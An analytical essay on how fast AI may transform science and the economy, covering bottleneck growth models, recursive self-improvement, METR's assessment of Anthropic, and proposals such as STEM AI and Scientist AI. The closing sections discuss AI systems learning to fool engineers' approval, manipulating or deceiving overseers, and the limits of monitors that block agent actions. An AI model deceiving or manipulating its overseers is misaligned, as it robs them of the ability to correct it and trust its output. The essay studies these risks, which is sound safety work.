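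Kevin Kelly grants that AI will speed up science, so his argument counts against transformation within days but not within a decade. He quotes a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few hours, and treats it as typical "thinkism", his term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. AlphaFold weakens this example because it predicts protein structures without a new experiment for each, though only because it could learn from decades of earlier experiments.

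Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the opposite case. Stars start to flicker in a binary code, one bit per second. After about seven weeks, humanity has a single picture of some 4.2 million bits from an unknown universe, and the next picture arrives ten years later. The people in the story have an average IQ of 140 and plenty of time. They work out from the first picture that it probably shows a space with five dimensions, and by the third they understand a good part of that universe's physics. The aliens who sent the pictures think so slowly that only moments pass for them while humanity does this. Humanity eventually persuades one of them to mix the contents of some vials, which then build tiny machines without the aliens ever suspecting anything.

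Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. In theory, three frames could contain enough information for this. One bit of data can at best halve the remaining possibilities on average, so 20 bits could pick out one hypothesis from about a million, and a frame of video contains far more than 20 bits.

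A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replies that hardly any of those bits would concern gravity. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. On video the apples fall side by side, which an observer could explain equally well by supposing that the camera was in an accelerating spaceship. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build a balance with a 160-kilogram ball and shield it from the air. The blog post includes pictures of an apple and some grass, which titotal later reveals are computer graphics made without any code for general relativity, so an AI that deduced the theory from them would have been wrong about the world they show.

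Yudkowsky claims only that the AI would consider the theory, which a very fast mathematician might do. To rely on it, the AI would need observations that rule out the alternatives, and titotal is right that making these usually requires special equipment. The story is more convincing about fields where the evidence exists but nobody has put it together. Even the story's human geniuses learn a great deal by reading the aliens' physics papers.

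Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks biology has many such opportunities. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things stay the same, much as an economist might ask how much extra pilots help an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five things that limit the benefit:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- missing data
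- events that are inherently unpredictable
- people's laws and habits
- the laws of physics

Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these obstacles over time. For example, it might invent laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. He points out that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He also notes that the same few researchers often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. He concludes that having many more talented researchers could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold.

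Amodei's evidence is somewhat selective, because discoveries look obvious afterwards and nobody counts the ideas that seemed just as promising and failed. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks he is too cautious, and doubts anyone can be confident that most of the limits he describes are unavoidable.

Amodei and Kelly both think that an AI has to act in the world to make scientific progress, and Amodei's AI would control laboratory robots and tell people which experiments to run. They seem to disagree mainly about how many experiments a better researcher could skip. Suppose a project takes ten rounds, each with a year of thinking followed by a year of experiment. An AI that thought instantly would cut it from 20 years to ten. If the AI also chose its experiments so well that it needed only three rounds, the project would take three years. Once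 thinking takes no time, the project can only get faster by needing fewer rounds, and nobody knows how many rounds an AI could skip in cancer research. If regulators required a five-year trial at the end, the project would take at least five years however clever the AI was.

### Speed limits on invention, application and diffusion

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument about waiting from laboratories to the whole economy. They describe separate limits on how fast people can invent AI methods, turn them into applications, and adopt those applications.

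They think invention could slow down because AI researchers crowd around popular ideas, as happened when the field neglected neural networks for decades. They cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Their example of an application is the software that chooses what people see on social media, which uses general AI models but also needs something like a million lines of ordinary code.

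The limit on invention has not prevented fast progress since then. Scores on the hardest mathematics tests rose from almost zero to almost perfect in little over a year, mostly through methods that already existed. The example about ordinary code is also somewhat weaker now that AI writes a lot of it.

The argument in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI spreads slowly is stronger. The paper cites a review of about 50 uses of statistics to predict what individuals will do, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old methods, partly because complicated models are harder to test for safety. The paper also warns that counting users makes adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours.

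Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out two replies. One is that firms had to reorganise work around earlier technologies, while a sufficiently flexible AI could adapt to the work as it is. A company that hires an accountant doesn't usually redesign its accounts department, and the new accountant is useful within a few months. If an AI could learn a job in the same way, firms could adopt it about as fast as they can hire, and the decades it took factories to reorganise around electric motors would be a poor guide to how long AI adoption will take.

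The other reply is that cautious firms may not be able to control how quickly AI is adopted. A start-up or a country with few rules could adopt it first and take their business, much as Uber took business from taxi companies by disregarding taxi laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good counterexample to the second reply. Cruise developed self-driving cars more aggressively than Waymo and had a worse safety record. It lost its licence and fell behind. This suggests that regulators can make rushing a disadvantage where mistakes kill people, but it is weaker evidence about advertising or bookkeeping.

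The first reply seems more serious to me because it doesn't depend on anyone taking risks. But it assumes an AI that can learn reliably on the job, and Andon Labs' AI shop manager, which lost track of its own attendance policy, could not yet do this in 2026. If later systems can, much of the evidence from past technologies will stop applying to office work.

### The bottleneck model

Even a very capable AI in wide use might not raise total output much. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) builds on an observation by the economist William Baumol. When an industry's productivity grows quickly, its products become cheap and it often shrinks as a share of the economy, while the share of slowly improving industries grows. Growth may then depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

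A simple version of the model treats output as a weighted harmonic mean of productivity at different tasks:

Y = 1 / (s₁/A₁ + s₂/A₂ + …)

Y is output, A is productivity at each task and s is the task's weight. The weights add up to 1, and every A starts at 1. Output behaves like the average speed of a journey. If a driver could cover a fifth of the route instantly, the journey would take 80 per cent as long, so the average speed would rise by only 25 per cent. Similarly, unlimited productivity in 20 per cent of tasks raises output by 25 per cent. Output doubles if productivity is unlimited in half of tasks, and rises tenfold if it is unlimited in 90 per cent.

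Expanding the range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than making it even better at a few. If AI makes people ten times as productive at half of all tasks, output rises to 1.82 times its original level. Making AI infinitely good at those tasks would raise output only to twice its original level, while a tenfold improvement in 60 per cent of tasks would raise it to 2.17 times. If writing software has a weight of 2 per cent, unlimited software would make the economy only about 2 per cent richer.

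These results depend heavily on how well plenty of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, things are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The harmonic mean assumes that σ is 0.5. More generally, unlimited productivity in a share f of tasks multiplies output by

(1 − f)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The table shows the result for three values of σ.

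| Share of tasks with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1.1 times | 1.25 times | 2.4 times |
| 50 per cent | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 90 per cent | 2.7 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |

If σ is 1 or more, an AI with unlimited productivity at just one task, such as writing software, would make total output unlimited. The table also assumes that people keep doing their current tasks. With σ at 0.5, total output would quadruple instead of doubling if workers moved from the automated half of the tasks to the other half and doubled its output.

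Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use 0.3 as their main estimate. They base their case for a low value on the history of computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, firms would presumably spend a growing share of their money on it.

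Jones and Tonetti also find that most past growth came from extending machines to more tasks. They estimate that 87 per cent of later growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would not have happened if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their machines. The figure is uncertain because the paper is a preliminary draft and they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement".

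In one economic model, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI instead automates the whole economy as fast as the computer industry has automated, growth explodes around 2060. The explosion happens only once machines can do the last remaining tasks.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of this but expects automation to come sooner. The fastest scenario it discusses from Jones and Tonetti has the economy growing 13 per cent a year by 2040, which would double it about every six years. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent, which would double it in under three years.

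*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives reasons why the model might be too pessimistic. The model assumes that new ideas help with all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding them up. It also treats all ideas alike, so it can't represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. Most importantly, the main limit on growth in the model is human labour, which improves slowly. An AI that works like an employee would add to the labour supply, and companies can build more computers much faster than a population can grow.

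Digital workers could remove bottlenecks in work done entirely on a computer. They would help less with tasks that require physical work or someone who can be held legally responsible, and if σ is low, even a few such tasks could slow growth considerably. The model doesn't specify when AI will be able to do these tasks, so two people who accept all of its equations could reasonably disagree by decades about when growth takes off.

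Bottlenecks don't slow harm in the same way. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that breaking a single link can make a chain useless. Someone using an AI that was superhuman only at software could do great damage by hacking the financial system, even if the same AI added little to output. Hanson makes a similar exception in his Overcoming Bias essay. He thinks one AI with a large lead in military and security software could upset the balance of power, though he worries less about this if many companies sell similar systems.

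### Testing Hanson's forecast

Hanson expects AI to take decades to spread through most of the economy, even if it improves explosively in mathematics and coding. He supports this partly by claiming that AI companies' revenue has "plateaued" far below what would justify their spending, and that the total pay of coders has not noticeably risen.

The claim that revenue has plateaued does not fit the figures up to September 2026. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue, the latest monthly figure multiplied by 12, at over $20 billion in 2025. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) reported in August that this figure had doubled. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) put it near $70 billion by late September, citing unnamed sources. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters,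 2026) put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion by the end of July. Revenue may have stalled since then, but a pause of a month or two would be weak evidence about the coming decades.

Hanson's argument about spending is stronger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue is less than a fifth of that. The comparison is rough, because data centres last for several years and also serve other businesses. But revenue would have to keep growing fast for several more years to justify investment on this scale.

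Coders' pay is a worse test than Hanson suggests, because total pay can fall even when AI doubles productivity. Suppose AI lets each coder produce twice as much software, and the price of software halves. Firms then need 30 per cent fewer hours of coding if customers buy 40 per cent more software, but 50 per cent more hours if customers buy three times as much. Under the bottleneck model, which supports Hanson's forecast of slow growth, a task's share of income shrinks as people get better at it. Flat pay would be stronger evidence for him if customers were buying a lot more software, but Demirer, Musolff and Yang found no matching rise in downloads.

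The reader who dated the change in programming to 2025 adds that it is too early to look for an effect on wages. Large firms set pay and hiring once a year, and none had yet completed an end-of-year review or a hiring plan since executives began to adapt. Start-ups and AI companies can react faster, but they employ a small share of coders.

Annual planning is a reasonable explanation for why coders' work and pay have changed little so far, but it doesn't cover everything. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, find employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19 per cent below that of their peers, so some employers may have changed whom they hire before changing anyone's pay. The 2027 budgets will be the first that most large firms draw up with capable coding agents in mind. If coders' work and pay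 still look much the same at the end of that year, annual planning will no longer be a good explanation.

Figures on adoption fit Hanson's forecast better. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports Census figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies that report any effect on operating profit has stayed at 37 per cent.

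Productivity has barely risen either. Mint reported in February 2026 that generative AI's share of American work hours had risen from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent in mid-2025. In studies of real workplaces, people are 15 to 30 per cent more productive when they use it. Multiplying those gains by the 1.6-point increase in the share of hours suggests that AI added roughly 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively.

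Measured productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent in 2025, close to the long-run average. Frey prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder, which shows growth of only 0.2 per cent. He blames the weak growth on a "verification tax", the time people spend checking an AI's work when they are responsible for the result. He also worries that firms will hire and train fewer junior staff and later have nobody able to do the checking.

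We can't tell from the slow start whether the whole process will take five years or 30. Assuming Mint's two figures for work hours are eight months apart, AI's share will reach half of all work hours around 2030 if it keeps growing by the same percentage, or around 2044 if it keeps growing by the same number of percentage points. Two surveys aren't enough to distinguish these paths, and even heavy use might take years to raise productivity.

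Hanson proposes that AI companies carry liability insurance of around $100 billion per event, because he would rather not base policy on anyone's forecast, including his own. Insurers would charge little if they thought disaster unlikely, but enough to slow or stop development if they thought it likely.

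## AI research as a formal domain that improves AI itself

AI companies can use AI in their research before hospitals or banks adopt it. Much of this research consists of writing code and running it to see whether a model trains faster or scores higher, so large parts of it are a formal domain. An AI could do this work with little contact with society, much as AlphaGo Zero practised Go, but the product would be a more capable AI instead of a better Go player. That AI might have a large impact even if the system that built it never touched anything outside the company's computers, so a system's confinement may be a poor reason to expect its impact to be small.

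Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Some people reserve the term for a system that designs its successor without human help. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counters that an explosion need not follow if new ideas keep getting harder to find, or if the research runs short of something AI can't supply.

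### Which parts of AI research a machine can check

| Part of the work | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|
| Writing code | Mostly, by running tests |
| Making training faster | Yes, by timing how long a model takes to reach a set score |
| Raising benchmark scores | Yes, though a score can rise without the model becoming more useful |
| Judging a new idea | Only by trying it, which can take a large and expensive training run |
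| Choosing which problems to work on | No |
| Obtaining chips, power and real-world data | No, because this depends on factories, power companies and other people |

Training speed is an example of a checkable goal. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700. An AI can propose a change to the training code, time the result and keep the change if it helps. AlphaEvolve sped up code for Gemini this way.

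AI is already very good at this kind of optimisation. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally outperform people given eight to 40 hours for such problems, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. AI's judgement is improving too. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. But a single decision is easier to compare than a whole research programme, where one bad choice can waste months.

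Tests of whole projects are less encouraging. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research and reports weaknesses in both research taste and execution. Four attempts are a very small sample, but they give some reason to doubt that AI can yet run a research project alone. An earlier study by Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's, but a highly rated idea can still fail when someone tries it.

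Experiments also take much more computing power than games of Go. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. A company with a million AI researchers would still have to decide which of them could use the chips. Getting more chips running takes cooperation from people outside the company, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A computer can check the results of AI research, but the research is less self-contained than Go because people have to build and power the computers it needs.

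### When the loop sustains itself

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of AI software, so that it needs half as much computing for the same result, lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Whether progress speeds up then depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Progress speeds up if r is more than 1 and slows down if r is less than 1.

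This is because each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, while the number of AI researchers has doubled. The time it takes is therefore multiplied by

2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 2, this comes to 1.41 / 2, or about 0.71, so each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is 0.5, it comes to 4 / 2, or 2, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The table uses an assumed first doubling time of one year in both cases.

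| Doubling of efficiency | Time if r = 2 | Time if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 96 months |
| Total for a 16-fold gain | about 2.5 years | 15 years |

With r at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. That can't happen, so something the formula leaves out, such as the physical limits of chips, would have to stop the process first. But even a few years of acceleration could produce far more capable systems.

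In practice AI does only part of the research, and doubling software efficiency doesn't double the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a more general condition. The loop sustains itself if

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research, r, is estimated at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and each doubling of efficiency is estimated to add about 4.5 points. With r at 1, research effort also has to double by the time the score has risen 4.5 points, which means growing by about 15 per cent for each point. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

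The gain so far seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, so a doubling of software efficiency would bring only about 48 per cent more research, or 0.56 of a doubling. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, which would make the loop weaker still. But they also expect each new point to add more to research than earlier points did, so the average since early 2025 may understate the loop's current strength.

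The result is also sensitive to r. One estimate they list is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. That would raise r to about 2.1 and the strength of the loop from 0.56 to about 1.2, just enough for the loop to sustain itself. On the other hand, OpenAI says the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing that much faster than before, r could be lower than 1. It seems more likely than not that the loop could not yet sustain itself in mid-2026, but the evidence is thin.

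A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. Suppose that every 1 per cent of progress brings enough extra research for another 0.5 per cent. The total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

so progress becomes twice as fast and then stops accelerating, provided that staff and chips keep growing at their old rates. By the same calculation, a strength of 0.56 would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast. A company whose progress has doubled in speed may therefore be in an accelerating loop, or it may be settling at a new constant pace.

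Even a self-sustaining acceleration can be temporary. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress can also stall on the steps that AI doesn't speed up, as in the bottleneck model of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as running a finished model more efficiently, and less with new designs for the model itself, so progress could come in spurts.

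Each cycle of the loop also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity. A better training method doesn't help researchers until someone has trained a model with it, so even a strong loop would probably take months rather than days to show large effects.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

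The best outside evidence about how far this has gone comes from METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. METR isn't fully independent of the research by Cunningham and colleagues, since Cunningham works there.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal data on computing, staffing and the test scores of unreleased models. They published their conclusions on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not surprise them.

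This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks. It relies largely on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores on this version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, but METR also had data on newer models that the company has not released.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives two explanations that METR considers for the lower estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more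 closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case the lower estimate could be misleading.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, as estimated, this would mean that it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution.

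Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome evidence of rapid progress.

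METR has also criticised Anthropic's own account of its progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. According to ETV Bharat, METR also found that the company's public report understated how much progress was speeding up.

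None of this shows that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it received more data. A loop with a strength of one half would also roughly double the speed.

### How much of the research AI does

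The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considers these polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual speed isn't the same as the company's speed.

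There is good reason not to take such answers literally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if an earlier claim of a fourfold gain were true, the company should be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but employees who could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. Employees may instead be thinking of the tasks on which AI helps most, or counting work they wouldn't otherwise have done.

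METR (2026) tried to avoid part of this problem by asking 349 technical workers, surveyed between February and April, how much more value they created with AI, and not just how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher can now build an interactive chart in minutes, but the chart may not be worth the hours it would have taken without AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the survey, workers typically reported creating 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These figures are still self-reported, but they are much lower than Anthropic's.

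Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) of METR calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents must have at least doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality is also doubtful, since other developers write far more code than before but haven't released correspondingly more software.

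The surveys and code counts don't measure how much research AI can do without people. According to METR's account of Anthropic, research speeds up mainly because AI assists people, and AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could soon change.

### What faster progress on checkable tasks would lead to

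If this evidence points to fast progress, better mathematics and code would soon lead to systems that can learn any job. AI researchers could work on how models learn as well as how well they code. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that discovers how to learn from very few examples and update itself while in use. Such a system could pick up an office's unwritten rules as a new employee does, so much of the usual delay in adopting a technology would disappear. Revenue from these systems could also pay for more chips and data, which would help AI improve itself further.

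In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. Such an AI would not necessarily be able to do every job, but it would remove the need for human researchers in the part of the loop that matters most to the fast reading.

The weak point in this argument is that an automated research loop improves what it can measure. A way of learning that helped an AI run a shop might not improve its coding score, so the loop could discard it. Companies could add a test for learning on the job, but it would have to resemble real jobs closely. AI agents make good profits in Andon Labs' simulated business, but the company's real shops still struggle.

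On Overcoming Bias, Hanson favours a slower interpretation of METR's result and lists other explanations for the acceleration, including a one-time jump, models tuned to the metrics, and a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning. METR's finding about training computing power doesn't fully rule out the last explanation, because a company can shift computing power from one kind of training to another without increasing the total any faster. Even if the acceleration is real and continues, Hanson expects little of it to carry over to other work.

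Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve AI research, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output, and show how the narrow ones could keep improving while the broad ones level off. The loop in which AI improves AI research needs only the narrow ones to sustain itself. Suppose that one doubling of software efficiency adds four points to a broad skill such as managing people, the next adds two, the next one, and so on. The total gain will never reach eight points, however quickly the doublings arrive. This could happen if broad skills depend on data that nobody has collected. If every doubling instead added four points, a faster loop would improve the broad skill faster.

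They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with breakthroughs in mathematics and perhaps computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields. This fits the transfer experiments, in which practice on formal problems helped mostly with other formal problems. But those experiments tested what a model learns from practice, not what happens when AI researchers invent new ways to learn, so they are only moderate evidence against the fast reading.

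Even on the slow reading, AI research could still have a large impact outside the company. AI systems would get better at finding flaws in software as their other coding skills improved. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small technical lead could grow into a large difference in power between companies or countries. An AI system could therefore matter a great deal to national security years before it affected the productivity of the average firm.

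More results in mathematics and coding won't settle which reading is right, because both would lead us to expect them. It would be more useful to know whether AI has also started to improve faster at work that has no verifier and that developers have not trained it to do. The Remote Labor Index can't show this yet, because it began in October 2025. Its automation rate rose quickly after that, but there is no earlier rate of improvement to compare.

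A better test would give each new model an unfamiliar job, such as running a small shop, and count how many corrections it needs from a person before it can work reliably alone. The testers would have to choose the job after the model's training ends, so that its developers could not prepare it for that job. If the number of corrections falls faster across many different jobs as AI research speeds up, the fast reading is probably right. If benchmark scores keep rising at twice their old pace for another two years and new models still need about as much correction as Luna did, that would be strong evidence for the slow reading.

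## Whether a system confined to abstract problems is easier to control

On the slow reading, AI would be superb at mathematics and code for years while remaining mediocre at much else. Some safety researchers have proposed building such lopsided systems on purpose, because they expect them to be easier to control. Control here means that people can stop a system, correct it and rely on it not to work against them.

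### Training without people

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes one called "STEM AI" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these fields. They would use transparency tools, which examine what a network is computing, to check that its computations stay within those fields. The model might learn a great deal about molecules, but it would learn nothing about people and so would be much worse at tricking them.

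In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case for AI without "human models", by which they mean anything an AI has learned about what people want or how they think and behave. Their main example is an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Engineers test it on invented cities, and the designs look sensible. If the AI knows nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have found a design that impresses engineers but works badly.

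Engineers' approval could become a much less reliable sign of a good design if the AI learns what they like. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the AI's designs are good, and that engineers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Then 90 per cent of the approved designs are good. If the AI has learned what engineers like, so that they approve 80 per cent of its bad designs, only 53 per cent of the approved designs are good.

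Leaving out human models doesn't completely prevent an AI from fooling its engineers. If they keep rejecting odd designs and adjusting the AI, they will gradually select for versions that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than in an AI with human models, since it acts only when somebody revises the system.

They also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an AI's goal, an AI meant to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, which is a nuisance, but an AI meant to satisfy human preferences will work against those preferences, which could be a catastrophe. Knowledge of people would also help a faulty system predict which mistakes its overseers will make.

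Garrabrant has since put more weight on a different reason. It may be fairly easy to tell whether a network is thinking about physics or about people, but it is much harder to tell whether a system that has to think about people is serving or manipulating them. Developers of a STEM AI could treat any thought about people as a warning sign.

### Limiting agency instead of subject matter

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called "Scientist AI" that could learn about any subject, including people, but would have no goals. Its world model generates theories that might explain the data, and a second part uses these theories to estimate how probable an answer is. A user could ask how likely a drug is to damage the liver and receive a probability with an explanation, but the system wouldn't try to get the drug approved. Unlike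 STEM AI, which limits what a system knows about, Scientist AI limits its agency, the ability to pursue goals by acting on the world.

A prediction can affect what happens. For example, a forecast that a candidate will lose may persuade her supporters to stay at home. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues would therefore have the system answer as if it did not exist or could not affect events. They also expect more computing power to make the system safer, because its training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing should bring it closer to that solution. Nobody can test this argument properly until someone builds a capable version of the system. Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea.

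Scientist AI could also supervise other systems. Before an AI agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if the probability was too high. The limit would be hard to set for agents that act often. If it were one in 100,000, an agent that took a million actions, each with a risk just below the limit, would still cause harm about ten times.

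### The argument for confinement

The safety argument for a system like STEM AI has four premises:

1. The system cannot manipulate people, because it has no model of them.
2. It cannot act on anything outside its domain.
3. It is still useful enough to be worth building.
4. Its users keep it confined.

If all four hold, people can benefit from a very capable AI with little risk of losing control of it. Scientist AI doesn't need to be ignorant of people, because its safety depends on having no goals that manipulation could serve. It still has to be useful, and its users have to keep it from becoming part of an agent.

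### Whether the system lacks a model of people

AlphaGo Zero had no model of people, but most mathematics systems of 2026 do, because they are language models that learned from human writing before they were trained on problems with checkable answers. Claude's knowledge extends beyond mathematics even when it is working on a theorem. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, language models of this kind out-argued champion debaters.

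Developers could try to train a mathematics system without human writing, but Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers. Developers could strip authors' names and comments from the files in Lean's mathematical library, but the choice of theorems would still reflect what mathematicians find interesting. A system would probably need far more information than this to become good at deception. The method's inefficiency seems a bigger problem than these small leaks, because a model that starts without human text learns very little from verifiable rewards.

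People can partly follow a language model's reasoning because it learned how to reason from them. A STEM AI that had to discover how to reason by trial and error might do so in a way that nobody could follow. That would make it less safe, because its developers need to know what it is reasoning about.

A sufficiently capable system might also learn about people after training. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thinks STEM AI could be fairly safe if it was only somewhat smarter than people. But a far more intelligent system with goals would benefit from more resources, and so from learning about the world that contains them. It might learn about people quickly and then deceive them. Hubinger likewise expects the best possible STEM AI would have aims that conflict with ours, and relies on transparency tools to keep such aims from developing.

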